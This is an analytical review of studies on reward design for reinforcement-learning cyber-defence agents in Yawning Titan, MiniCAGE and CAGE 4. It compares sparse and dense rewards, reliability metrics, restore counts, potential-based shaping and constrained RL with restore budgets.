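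These figures also don't show how much luck affects training. In the 50-node network with decoys and the defender moving first, two of the 25 SP agents failed, each averaging about 17 compromised nodes. If the episodes of all 25 agents had been pooled, the worst 5% would all have come from those two, and the tail risk would have been at least 17. The published averages imply about 1.4, so Bates and colleagues must have calculated CVaR separately for each agent and then averaged the results.

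That validly measures how a typical trained agent behaves, but someone who trains and deploys a single agent also risks getting a bad one. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a separate measure of this risk, called risk across runs, which applies CVaR to the final performance of all the training runs. With 25 runs, the worst 5% is roughly the single worst agent. Bates and colleagues do not report this measure, although it would be the most relevant for the 50-node results.

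### How steady training is

The two reliability measures in the 2026 paper also come from Chan and colleagues, who developed them because deep reinforcement learning can give very different results when only the random seed changes. They found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

Dispersion across time (DT) measures how unstable learning is within one run. The method takes the change in return between successive points on the training curve, finds the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) of those changes within a sliding window, and averages the results. If the return goes from 10 to 12, 14 and 16, every change is 2, so DT is 0. If it goes from 10 to 18, 9 and 20, the changes are 8, −9 and 11, so DT is high. Steady improvement doesn't count as instability because DT uses changes in the return instead of the returns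 themselves.

In Yawning Titan with decoys, the average DT values of PPO agents, in thousandths, were 0.08 for SPN, 0.09 for SN, 0.11 for SP, 2.33 for DN and 2.45 for CDN. Agents trained with the sparse rewards look more than 20 times as steady as those trained with the dense ones.

But DT depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the changes in return ten times as large, even if the agent behaved identically. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend dividing by the range of performance during training. Bates and colleagues' definition omits this step, and their DT figures for DN tend to rise steeply with the number of nodes, as unnormalised figures would. Values of a few thousandths are oddly small for returns in the hundreds, so Bates and colleagues may have rescaled the figures in some other way that they don't report.

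If the published figures are unnormalised, most of the apparent difference in steadiness comes from the size of the rewards. A rough correction is to divide each DT by the range of its reward. DN's reward spans as many points per step as there are nodes, an average of 17.4 across the five network sizes, while SP's spans one. DN's DT of 2.33 then becomes 0.13, barely above SP's 0.11. With DQN, the correction reverses the ranking, as DN's 5.83 becomes 0.34, below SP's 0.70.

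Results for individual settings in the 2025 paper suggest that some real differences would remain after the correction. With 50 nodes, no decoys and the attacker moving first, DN's DT was 14.97 thousandths. Dividing by 50 gives 0.30, while SP's figure rounds to 0, so SP was clearly steadier. With decoys and the defender moving first, DN's corrected figure is about 0.10 and SP's is 0.94, so DN was steadier.

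A low DT doesn't always mean good training either. SN has nearly the lowest average because its agents often stopped improving, and a flat curve has no fluctuations. SP agents in the 50-node network without decoys had a DT of 0.02 when the defender moved first, even though nearly all of those runs failed. DT is useful for comparing runs that reach a similar standard, but here the sparse rewards' low DTs come from both quick success and early failure.

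### Whether repeated runs agree

Dispersion across runs (DR) measures how similar the results are when training is repeated. The basic version is the interquartile range of the average returns from the different runs. A low value means that a designer needs fewer attempts to get a good agent. Bates and colleagues use only the last 20% of training and normalise each run's average return Rᵢ before they calculate the range:

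R′ᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

For PPO in Yawning Titan with decoys, the normalised DR was 0.12 for both SP and DN, 0.17 for SN, 0.19 for SPN and 0.31 for CDN. The paper reports a difference of two orders of magnitude between dense and sparse rewards, but these figures do not show one. SP and DN are equal, and SPN is worse than DN.

The normalisation makes even these small differences hard to interpret. Bates and colleagues do not define μ and σ, but the natural reading is that they are the mean and standard deviation of the runs for that reward. If so, the normalisation removes the spread that DR is meant to measure. Five runs with returns of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 would have the same DR as five with returns of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. DR would reflect only the shape of the distribution, such as whether most runs cluster together with a few far away.

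The number of runs that reach the best possible policy is better evidence because, unlike DT and DR, it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. In the ten-node network with decoys, when the attacker moved first, all 25 SP runs and all 25 SPN runs reached that policy, compared with 7 for DN, 5 for CDN and none for SN. When the defender moved first, the counts were 25 for SP, 18 for SPN, 4 for DN, 3 for CDN and 1 for SN.

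These results support the conference summary's claim that agents trained on simple sparse rewards are far more reproducible, as long as the agent can learn from the reward in that setting. In the 50-node network with random order, SP was less predictable than DN because a few SP runs were excellent and most were poor, while all the DN runs were poor. A designer who can train many agents and keep the best one would still prefer SP there, but a designer who trains only one agent would probably get a bad defender with either reward.

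### A smaller lead in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE's hosts have different roles and sit in three subnets, so it is a better test of whether the findings extend beyond identical nodes in a line. Bates and colleagues trained agents in MiniCAGE for 2.5 million steps. These are the results for PPO.

| Training reward | Score | 95% interval | Best 5% | Worst 5% | DT (thousandths) | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
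| SP | 1.29 | 1.24–1.34 | 0.97 | 3.11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| SPN | 1.35 | 1.23–1.48 | 0.97 | 2.93 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| CDN (default) | 1.41 | 1.31–1.51 | 1.06 | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| SN | 2.77 | 2.66–2.87 | 1.85 | 3.64 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The order of the average scores fits the Yawning Titan results, but the top three are close together. SP leads the default reward by 0.12 hosts, and their 95% intervals overlap slightly. The difference could still be real, but it is about twice its standard error, so the evidence is borderline. SPN's lead of 0.06 hosts could easily be due to chance.

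SP's advantage over the default reward may be larger than it looks, because the score seems to include User0, the host the attacker always controls. Even the best 5% of episodes score about 1 under the top three rewards. If User0 is included, the part of the score the defender can influence is about 0.29 hosts for SP and 0.41 for the default reward, so SP reduces it by nearly 30%.

The lead is still much smaller than in Yawning Titan, where SP scored 0.90 and CDN 2.71 in the ten-node network with the same order of play and decoys available. MiniCAGE is about the same size and considerably more realistic, so the results don't support the conference summary's claim that the advantage grows with realism. The gap may be narrower because the designers of CAGE 2 tailored its default reward to this network, whereas CDN in Yawning Titan is a generic imitation of such rewards.

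The ranking reverses in the worst 5% of episodes. Agents trained on SP averaged 3.11 compromised hosts and those trained on SPN averaged 2.93, compared with 2.02 for agents trained on the default reward. SP's tail risk is about 50% higher than the default reward's. This conflicts with the abstract, which says that sparse rewards "uniquely offer" both better training reliability and more effective agents with lower-risk policies.

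Excluding the worst 5% of episodes widens SP's advantage from 0.12 to 0.19, with SP averaging about 1.19 and the default reward about 1.38. An agent trained on SP usually protects MiniCAGE better but occasionally protects it much worse. On these figures, a company might choose SP if it could recover easily from a bad day, and the default reward if it could not.

Bates and colleagues attribute the worse tail to the rare disruptions of the operational server discussed earlier. Too little exploration in training may explain those disruptions. If the worst episodes involve that server, the ground truth score understates how bad they are, because it counts the server as one of 13 hosts.

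The DQN results make an explanation specific to PPO less likely. With DQN, the average scores were 1.48 for SP, 1.51 for SPN and 1.57 for the default reward, and the tail risks were 2.97, 2.85 and 2.32. SP and SPN again had better averages but worse tail risks than the default reward. Insufficient exploration could still be the cause, since both algorithms ran with mostly default settings and no tuning for this task.

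The reliability figures for MiniCAGE are mixed. At face value, training on SP and SPN was steadier within a run (a DT of 0.34 and 0.36, compared with 0.55 for the default reward) but varied more between runs (a DR of 0.46 and 0.47, compared with 0.31). But the default reward can subtract more than 10 points in a single step, while SP's rewards span only one point, so correcting DT for scale could easily make the default reward the steadier of the two. DR has the same normalisation problem as before, so its higher values for SP and SPN aren't strong evidence against sparse rewards. With DQN, the three DR values are nearly equal, at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.43.

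Bates and colleagues do not report how many MiniCAGE runs reached a good policy, the most informative measure of reliability in Yawning Titan. They also report no MiniCAGE results for other orders of play. In Yawning Titan, switching from the standard order to the random one widened SP's lead over DN in networks of up to 20 nodes. It is unknown whether the switch would do the same in MiniCAGE or how it would affect the tail.

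## How often trained defenders use costly actions

In MiniCAGE, agents trained on SP restored hosts less often than agents that lost a point for every restore, even though SP gives an agent no direct reason to limit restores. Bates and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that sparse rewards without numerical penalties can produce agents that "make sparing use of costly defensive actions". The table shows average action counts for a 100-step episode.

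| Trained on | Restores of user hosts | Restores of enterprise hosts | Restores of the operational server | All restores | All uses of Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 62.9 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 66.3 | 15.4 |
| SPN | 62.9 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 75.2 | 10.6 |
| CDN (default) | 16.3 | 57.4 | 11.9 | 85.6 | 3.3 |
| SN | 6.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 28.6 | 14.3 |

SP agents restored hosts 22% less often than CDN agents, and SPN agents 12% less often. SN agents restored hosts least often, but they let the attacker disrupt the operational server about five times per episode. A low restore count can mean that the defender has contained the attack or that it is failing to respond.

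SP and CDN agents differed more in where they used restores than in how many they used. About 95% of SP's restores were on user hosts, while 81% of CDN's were on enterprise hosts or the operational server. Restoring a server probably disrupts more people than restoring a user host, although neither reward function includes this difference. The counts imply that SP agents caused less total disruption than CDN agents as long as restoring a server is at least 0.71 times as disruptive as restoring a user host. That condition is easy to meet, so SP's advantage doesn't depend on an exact estimate of how disruptive each restore is.

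### How early containment saves restores

The B-line attacker reaches the enterprise servers through a user host. If the defender cleans that host in time, the attacker has to start again there, and the defender has no enterprise servers to clean. A defender that waits may have to restore the same servers repeatedly.

The default reward gives an agent little immediate reason to act early, because restoring a host once carries the same penalty as leaving a user host compromised for ten steps. SP gives its +1 only when no host is compromised, so the agent has as much immediate reason to clean a user host as a server.

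Early containment mostly shifted cleaning from Restore to Remove. Per episode, SP agents used Restore 19 fewer times than CDN agents but used Remove 12 more times. Counting both actions, SP agents tried to clean a host 82 times and CDN agents 89 times.

SP doesn't penalise Remove or Restore, so its agents had no incentive to choose Remove, the gentler action, for the users' sake. CDN agents had that incentive, because the default reward penalises only Restore, but they used Remove just 3.3 times. This may be because the attacker moves first, so it can exploit a host in one step and gain root access in the next, before the defender has reacted. Remove no longer works by then, so the defender must anticipate the exploit for Remove to help.

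Decoys may also have helped SP agents contain the attacker. SP agents placed an average of 5.0 decoys on enterprise hosts, compared with 1.9 for CDN agents. Because the two groups also differed in their early restores, the counts can't separate the effect of the decoys from that of the restores.

### Sparing only by comparison

SP restores a host in 66 of 100 steps, which is not sparing by ordinary standards. If these restores were spread evenly over the four user hosts that the attacker doesn't permanently control, each would be wiped about once every six steps. If a step were an hour, an office worker would lose their computer about four times a day.

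Results from the original competition show that far fewer restores can be enough. Kiely and colleagues note that the highest possible score in CAGE 2 is zero, which requires the defender never to use Restore. No event earns points and each restore loses one, so an agent can't have restored more times than the number of points it lost. Thirteen entrants averaged between about −11 and −30 against B-line over 100 steps, so none of them can have averaged more than about 30 restores. The competition winner, retrained in a corrected simulator in 2023, scored −16.0, so it can have averaged at most 16 restores.

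CDN agents trained on the same reward made 85.6 restores. MiniCAGE is not identical to the competition simulator, but its handling of the penalty is unlikely to explain the difference in restores. When Emerson and colleagues compared the two versions, one of their scripted defenders, "react-restore", earned closely matching total rewards in both.

Training is a more likely cause. The MiniCAGE agents trained for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes, with mostly default settings. The retrained competition winner trained for 75,000 episodes and used a design developed for this task. The default reward ranks a policy that loses 16 points far above one that makes 86 restores, so the CDN agents restored so often because they failed to find a much better policy, not because the reward favoured frequent restores.

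This weakens the comparison between SP and CDN. SP agents saved 19 restores per episode, while the competition results suggest that a better-trained agent could save at least 55 under the default reward. SP may still be better for a designer with a limited training budget, since its agents used fewer restores after the same amount of training.

### The order of play in Yawning Titan

In Yawning Titan, SP agents restored nodes much more or much less often than CDN agents, depending on who moved first. The next table shows average restores per 100 steps with decoys available. The last three columns give the total penalty for each agent's actions under CDN, which deducts 0.5 points for a restore and 0.25 for a decoy. Bates and colleagues do not report these totals, which are calculated here from their published counts.

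| Order of play | SP restores | DN restores | CDN restores | SP cost | DN cost | CDN cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 100.0 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 45.3 |
| Defender first | 0.6 | 59.8 | 41.1 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 35.0 |
| Random | 59.1 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 39.8 | 47.3 | 44.8 |

SP agents had the lowest costs in two of the three turn orders. They had the highest costs when the attacker moved first, because they restored a node at every step.

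The cost assigned to a decoy is arbitrary, but it has little effect on the result. When the defender moves first, SP costs less than CDN as long as a decoy costs less than about 98% as much as a restore. In the random order, the limit is about 94%. When the attacker moves first, SP costs more than CDN whenever a decoy costs less than a restore.

None of these agents held back from acting. They scanned in at most 1.3 steps out of 100 and spent the rest on restores and decoys, even when CDN penalised both. Their costs therefore depended only on how they divided their turns between restores and decoys. SP's costs were low when a decoy could stop the attack in advance and high when only a restore would work.

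In the random order, a decoy is usually the better choice in half the steps and a restore in the other half. SP agents split their actions fairly evenly, with 59 restores and 41 decoys. CDN agents used 81 restores and 18 decoys, so they probably restored nodes in many steps where a decoy would have been better.

Comparing DN with CDN isolates the effect of the action penalties, which only CDN has. Adding these mild penalties reduced restores by 7 to 19 per episode in all three orders, as a designer would want, and agents mostly placed decoys instead. But changing the main reward had a larger effect when the defender moved first or the order was random. In those orders, agents trained with SP, which also has no action penalties, made 30 to 59 fewer restores than DN agents.

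Agents can also restore fewer nodes because they defend poorly. When the attacker moved first, SP agents restored a node in every step and ended every step with a clean network. Under CDN, that policy would have scored −50 points per episode. Agents trained with CDN averaged −658. Action penalties accounted for about 45 of those points, about 5 fewer than for the SP policy, and compromised nodes accounted for the remaining 600 or so. Some of that loss may come from random actions during training, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion.

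Agents may also differ in ways these averages don't show. When the defender moved first, SPN agents made 33 restores and placed 67 decoys on average. Each agent may have mixed the two actions, or about a third of the agents may have restored in nearly every step while the others almost never did. Bates and colleagues don't report how much the counts varied between agents, and a designer who deploys a single agent would need to know which is true.

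### What the defender protects

In MiniCAGE, SP agents were much better than CDN agents at keeping the attacker out of the enterprise subnet, but let it disrupt the operational server more often. The table shows how many times per episode the attacker gained root access to a host (a takeover) and how often it then carried out Impact.

| Trained on | User host takeovers | Enterprise host takeovers | Operational server takeovers | Impacts |
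|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 20.64 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| SPN | 22.16 | 2.72 | 3.94 | 2.56 |
| CDN (default) | 4.20 | 21.80 | 8.12 | 0.03 |
| SN | 1.07 | 2.25 | 11.55 | 4.93 |

About 93% of the takeovers under SP were on user hosts. Bates and colleagues consider this better aligned with the aims of network security, because user hosts have the fewest privileges and matter least to operations.

CDN agents let the attacker take over the operational server about 25 times as often as SP agents did, but they nearly always evicted it before it could do damage. CDN agents allowed less than one Impact per 100 takeovers, compared with about 85 for SP agents. An SP agent has little chance to learn to evict the attacker from the server, because the attacker seldom gets that far. SP also gives a reward of 0 whether the attacker disrupts the server or merely controls it, so the agent has no additional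 incentive to prevent an Impact after a takeover.

SPN penalises Impact, yet its agents allowed about nine times as many Impacts as SP agents. A single failed training run could explain this. If there were 25 SPN agents, as in the main experiments, one that allowed 64 Impacts per episode would raise the average to 2.56 even if the others allowed none. In that case, most SPN agents may protect the operational server well, and the main danger would be deploying the failed one.

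Comparing restores with takeovers also gives a rough test of whether agents restored only when necessary. SP agents made about 3.0 restores per takeover and CDN agents about 2.5, so by this measure SP agents were no more selective. The extra restores weren't necessarily wasted, since some may have evicted attackers who had not yet gained root access. SP agents made fewer restores overall partly because the attacker achieved fewer takeovers.

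### Do the counts match the scores?

The default CAGE 2 reward combines restores, takeovers and Impacts into one score, so we should be able to estimate each agent's score from the counts. The estimate below assumes each takeover lasts one step. The three middle columns show points lost per episode, and the last three show scores per step.

| Trained on | Lost to restores | Lost to Impacts | Lost to takeovers | Estimated score | Published mean | Published median |
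|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 66.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −0.73 | −1.37 | −0.97 |
| SPN | 75.2 | 25.6 | 8.9 | −1.10 | −1.01 | −0.96 |
| CDN (default) | 85.6 | 0.3 | 30.3 | −1.16 | −0.99 | −1.09 |
| SN | 28.6 | 49.3 | 13.9 | −0.92 | −2.25 | −2.04 |

The estimates don't match the published means. SP has the best estimated score and CDN the worst, but CDN has the best published mean.

The length of the takeovers explains some of the mismatch. If the defender cleans a host in the same step that the attacker takes it over, the defender loses nothing for the takeover, so the estimate for CDN may be too low. If the attacker keeps a host for many steps, as it probably did under SN, the defender loses much more than estimated.

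Neither correction is enough for SP. Its published mean implies a loss of 137 points per episode, but restores and Impacts account for only 69. SP's ground truth score implies an average of 0.29 compromised hosts, excluding User0. Even if all of these were servers under root access, they would add only 29 points, for a total of 98, which leaves at least 39 points unexplained.

Bates and colleagues attribute the worse means of sparsely trained agents to Impacts on the operational server. But 0.28 Impacts per episode would lower SP's mean by only 0.03 per step, which is too little to explain why its mean is 0.40 below its median. The counts and the scores may come from different evaluations. Some figures differ slightly between the paper's table and its discussion, such as 0.28 and 0.24 Impacts under SP, which suggests that they ran more than one evaluation.

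The medians may describe a typical agent better than the means because a few disastrous runs affect them less. SP and SPN both do better than CDN on the medians and on the estimates from the counts. CDN does better only on the means, and SP's mean fits the other evidence least well.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a later challenge in the series, found a similar conflict. One group of defenders had a published score of −146.2, but in separate trials of the same defenders, restore penalties alone would have put the score below that. The audit concludes that either the published score omits the restore penalty or the defenders restored far less often in the scored runs.

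Actions in CAGE 4 can take several steps. If an agent gives a new command while it is still busy, the simulator drops the command without an error. An agent can therefore choose more restores than it carries out. Actions in CAGE 2 finish within one step, so dropped commands can't explain the mismatch in MiniCAGE.

### Did the penalty misdirect the agent?

Bates and colleagues argue that the restore penalty biased CDN agents towards restoring only enterprise hosts and the operational server. The location of CDN's restores and the large number of enterprise takeovers both fit this account.

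But user hosts don't seem to have stayed compromised for long under CDN agents. Subtracting User0 from their ground truth score of 1.41 leaves 0.41 compromised hosts per step, or 41 per episode, counting each host once for every step it is compromised. Enterprise hosts and the operational server account for at least 30 of these, which leaves at most 11 for user hosts. Once the attacker has discovered a server, it may be able to reach it directly from User0. In that case, cleaning the other user hosts would help mainly before the attacker discovers the servers, and the CDN agents' mistake would be acting too late at the start of the episode.

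Alternatively, CDN agents may have correctly protected what the designers valued most. Impacts have by far the largest penalty in the default reward, and CDN agents nearly eliminated them. For a factory that must run without interruption, it might be reasonable to sacrifice enterprise servers repeatedly to keep the operational server running.

However, the default reward doesn't justify that sacrifice. CDN agents suffered 0.25 fewer Impacts per episode than SP agents but made 19 more restores. Based on those two differences alone, the exchange would be worthwhile only if an Impact were at least as bad as about 77 restores, and the default reward treats it as only ten times as bad as a restore. Including the extra server takeovers would raise the required figure further. A designer who considered an Impact worse than 77 restores could still prefer the CDN agents, but would have good reason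 to change the reward.

The competition results suggest that both accounts overstate the restore penalty's role. Agents can protect the network under the default reward with far fewer restores, so insufficient training may explain much of what the CDN agents did. The penalty could still have contributed by making the better policy harder to find.

Training MiniCAGE agents on the default reward and varying only the restore penalty, with values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, would help to separate these explanations. If agents avoid restoring user hosts because of the penalty, lowering it should shift restores back to those hosts and reduce enterprise takeovers. If agents concentrate on servers because of the 10-point penalty for Impact, most restores should stay on servers even without a restore penalty. Repeating the experiment with longer training and tuned settings would show how much of the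 difference is due to poor learning. The comparison of DN and CDN in Yawning Titan can't separate these explanations, because all nodes in Yawning Titan have the same value.

A planner could show how many restores an optimal defender would use under a given reward. Hammar and colleagues' planner for CAGE 2 searches through possible future events before each action, instead of training a policy in advance. They prove that it converges to an optimal strategy as search time increases, and it matched the best trained agents with less than 15 seconds of search. Running it with each restore penalty would provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on PPO or DQN.

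The simplest test would be to run the already trained agents against CAGE 2's Sleep attacker, which does nothing, so every restore would be unnecessary. Bates and colleagues counted restores only against B-line, which attacks throughout the episode. An SP agent that has learned to wipe user hosts in most steps might keep doing so when there is no attack, since nothing in the SP reward would discourage it.

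## Shaping, constraints and separate objectives

In large networks, agents trained with SP often missed the best policy because a correct restore seldom earned an immediate reward. Extra rewards can ease this problem without changing which policy is best. SP also gives agents no reason to avoid disruption, however well they learn. Fixing that requires changing the goal, for example by limiting restores, scoring disruption separately, or requiring that services keep running.

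### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Reward shaping means adding rewards to the original ones in order to guide or speed up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of shaping that can't change the best policy. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that rates how promising each state is. Whenever the network moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward:

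F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of n steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If the task continues forever and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

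The theorem's converse, as *Robusta* (2021) states it, is that for any extra reward not of this form, there is some environment in which no policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes an exception for the harmless changes discussed earlier, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant.

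As an example, take a small network in which the attacker must go through a user host and an enterprise server to reach the operational server. Let Φ be minus the number of these machines the attacker has taken so far. With γ at 0.99, the extra rewards are:

| What happens in the step | Φ before and after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the user host | 0 to −1 | −0.99 |
| Attacker goes on to the enterprise server | −1 to −2 | −0.98 |
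| Nothing changes | −2 to −2 | +0.02 |
| Defender evicts the attacker from both machines | −2 to 0 | +2 |

The agent can't gain by letting the attacker in and then evicting it. If the first, second and fourth rows happen in succession, the discounted total is −0.99 − 0.97 + 1.96 = 0. With a plain bonus for each eviction, the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the attacker back in.

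SP struggled in large networks where the defender moves first and has no decoys, and a similar potential might help it there. If Φ is minus the number of compromised nodes, a restore that clears a node earns 0.99 more in that step than a scan would, even if dozens of other nodes are still compromised. DN gives similar immediate credit but changes the goal to minimising the total number of compromised nodes, whereas the potential would keep SP's goal of a clean network. Bates and colleagues did not include such a reward in their comparison.

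In fixed-length episodes, the designer needs to remove the leftover shaping term, and can do so by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. With γ at 0.99, the term is still 37% of the final potential after 100 steps, so the agent has an extra incentive to end in a high-potential state. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on circuit design, has the same term, which there depends on the final layout.

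The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from useful states. For example, an agent trained with a potential that tracks B-line's route to the server might learn little about the user hosts that Meander explores.

### Why a restore penalty has a different form

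A potential-based shaping reward F depends only on the states before and after a step. If a clean host stays clean whether the agent scans or restores it, both actions produce the same state transition, so F must be the same for both. A fixed penalty for restoring gives 0 for the scan and −k for the restore, so no potential function Φ can produce it.

Adding a count of past restores to the state and setting Φ to −k times that count would not get around this. Each restore would lower the agent's reward by about k, but the telescoping sum would still apply. The agent would get the whole amount back, partly through small bonuses in later steps and the rest when the potential returns to zero at the end.

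Some methods also let the potential depend on the action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add Φ(s, a) back to its estimated values before choosing an action. For a restore penalty, this correction cancels the penalty when the agent makes its choice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero during training. A designer could use it to discourage restores early in training, but the final agent would again have no reason to limit them.

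A designer who penalises restores because they hurt users wants the best policy to change, so the penalty belongs in the objective. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which is not a fault because it is meant for hints about how to reach a goal.

### Potentials when the defender can't see the attacker

Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether a suitable potential exists for cyber defence, where the agent sees only part of the network's state. The middle terms cancel for any potential that the simulator can compute at each step, even if the agent cannot see the full state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar argument for potentials that depend on the history of states. The harder problem is choosing a potential that helps the agent learn.

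The simulator tracks which hosts the attacker controls, so it could compute the potential from the true state. The agent would then lose 0.99 points when an intruder got in without changing the agent's observation. Its value function couldn't predict such losses well, which would make learning noisier.

If the potential instead counts only the hosts that look compromised, it penalises discovery. In CAGE 2, the Analyse action can reveal an intrusion that monitoring missed. The count then rises by one, and the agent loses 0.99 points. Later rewards make up for this loss, but an agent early in training may learn to avoid Analyse before it learns about them.

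A third option is to estimate the attacker's progress from all the defender's observations so far. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) combines PPO with a particle filter, which maintains many sampled guesses about the hidden state and updates them with each observation. The resulting agent learned a better strategy than the top method on the CAGE 2 leaderboard, in less training time. A designer could set the potential to the attacker's average progress across these guesses. If the filter's model of the attacker were wrong, the shaping reward would guide learning poorly, but the optimal policy would not change.

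### A budget for restores

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a designer limit disruption without choosing a penalty. The designer sets a budget, such as ten restores per episode, and training looks for the policy with the best protection among those that stay within it. If J_r is the expected protection score of a policy π and J_c is its expected number of restores, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ 10

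The usual method combines the two quantities into one function, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − 10)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it can't be negative. Training alternates between two steps. First, an ordinary algorithm such as PPO improves the policy so as to raise L. Then the multiplier changes according to how many restores the agent made on average in the latest batch of episodes, written Ĵ_c:

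λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − 10))

Here η is a small step size. If the agent is over budget, λ rises, and if it is under budget, λ falls.

While λ is fixed, the 10λ in the Lagrangian is a constant, so it can't affect which policy is best. The rest of the Lagrangian is the protection score minus λ for every restore. The multiplier is therefore an action penalty, which training adjusts until the budget holds. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point more generally: when the multipliers are fixed, the task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that standard algorithms can solve.

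Suppose η is 0.01 and the agent starts by making 66 restores per episode, as SP agents did in MiniCAGE. The first update raises the penalty from 0 to 0.56 points per restore. If the agent overreacts and stops restoring, each later update lowers the penalty by 0.1, so it takes six updates to return to zero. When the agent starts far over budget, the penalty can rise much faster than it falls, and the agent may restore too rarely for a long time.

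A fixed penalty also discourages every unnecessary restore, while a budget can stop discouraging them once the agent is within its limit. If the agent stays under ten restores per episode, λ falls to zero and restoring fewer hosts no longer improves its reward. An agent that faces no attacker could then restore nine healthy hosts per episode without being penalized.

### Fixed penalties compared with constraints

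*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gave an early example of how sensitive agents can be to the size of a fixed penalty. In one simulated walking task, agents with a penalty coefficient of 1 pursued reward and incurred very high constraint costs. With a coefficient of 5, they avoided those costs but never learned to earn any reward. The paper's constrained method found a workable balance automatically.

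The problem gets worse as requirements accumulate. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while it looked at a marker 90% of the time, stayed off lava 99% of the time and kept its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, in every combination:

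| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the main task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the main task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the main task well |

Roy's team then replaced the penalties with constraints. Each constraint limits how often an event may happen, so the designer can state the limit directly as a percentage. With one constraint at a time, the agents learned the task and met the limit. With five at once, the standard method failed in a different way. The agents met every limit but failed to reach the goal. They succeeded only after the team added another constraint requiring them to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

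A restore budget could fail in the same way, because a defender that never restores is always within budget. The comparison with the penalty searches is also inexact, because the five-constraint agents trained for 10 million steps and the penalty agents for 3 million. Still, Roy and colleagues note that several other studies found good policies with Lagrangian methods, including a safety benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019).

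*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that designers should generally use constraints for requirements they will not compromise on. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty coefficients tried hit that target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the constrained method's multiplier did. At the target, the constrained model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalised model that met the requirement. The penalty grid was coarse, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. Their experiments involve classification rather than agents, so they support the general argument more than any particular claim about cyber defence.

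Some outcomes are out of reach for any fixed penalty, however finely the designer tunes it. Ramirez and colleagues prove this with a short mathematical example, and the same thing can happen with restores. Suppose a defender has only three possible policies:

| Policy | Restores per episode | Clean steps per episode | Score with a penalty of λ per restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restore | 0 | 20 | 20 |
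| Restore selectively | 10 | 30 | 30 − 10λ |
| Restore often | 50 | 100 | 100 − 50λ |

With a strict limit of ten restores, restoring selectively is best. With a penalty λ instead, it scores higher than never restoring only if λ is below 1, and higher than restoring often only if λ is above 1.75, so no single penalty makes it the best policy.

They advise using a constraint for a requirement, such as a maximum amount of downtime that a company has promised its staff, and a penalty for a preference. A company has a preference if it would like fewer interruptions but would accept more of them for better protection. A constraint would give that company a sharper cut-off than it wants.

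### A constrained defender in CAGE 4

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applies constraints to CAGE 4, in which five blue agents defend a larger network over 500 steps. It sets three budgets per episode: 50 restores, 10 restores with no visible sign of an intruder, and 20 firewall changes. The table compares a multi-agent version of PPO, the same method with constraints, and a more elaborate design that also predicts how an attack might spread.

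| Method | Average restores per episode | Episodes with more than 50 restores |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 355.4 | 100% |
| Constraints | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Constraints and attack prediction | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The results come from three training runs per method, each tested on 200 episodes. The effect is too large to be chance, but part of the compliance comes from a fixed rule rather than learning. Both constrained methods include a guard that blocks further restores once the agents have used up the budget. In the elaborate design, the average is so close to 50 that the guard probably blocked restores often. Violations are still possible, perhaps because several agents can restore hosts in the same step when only one restore is left.

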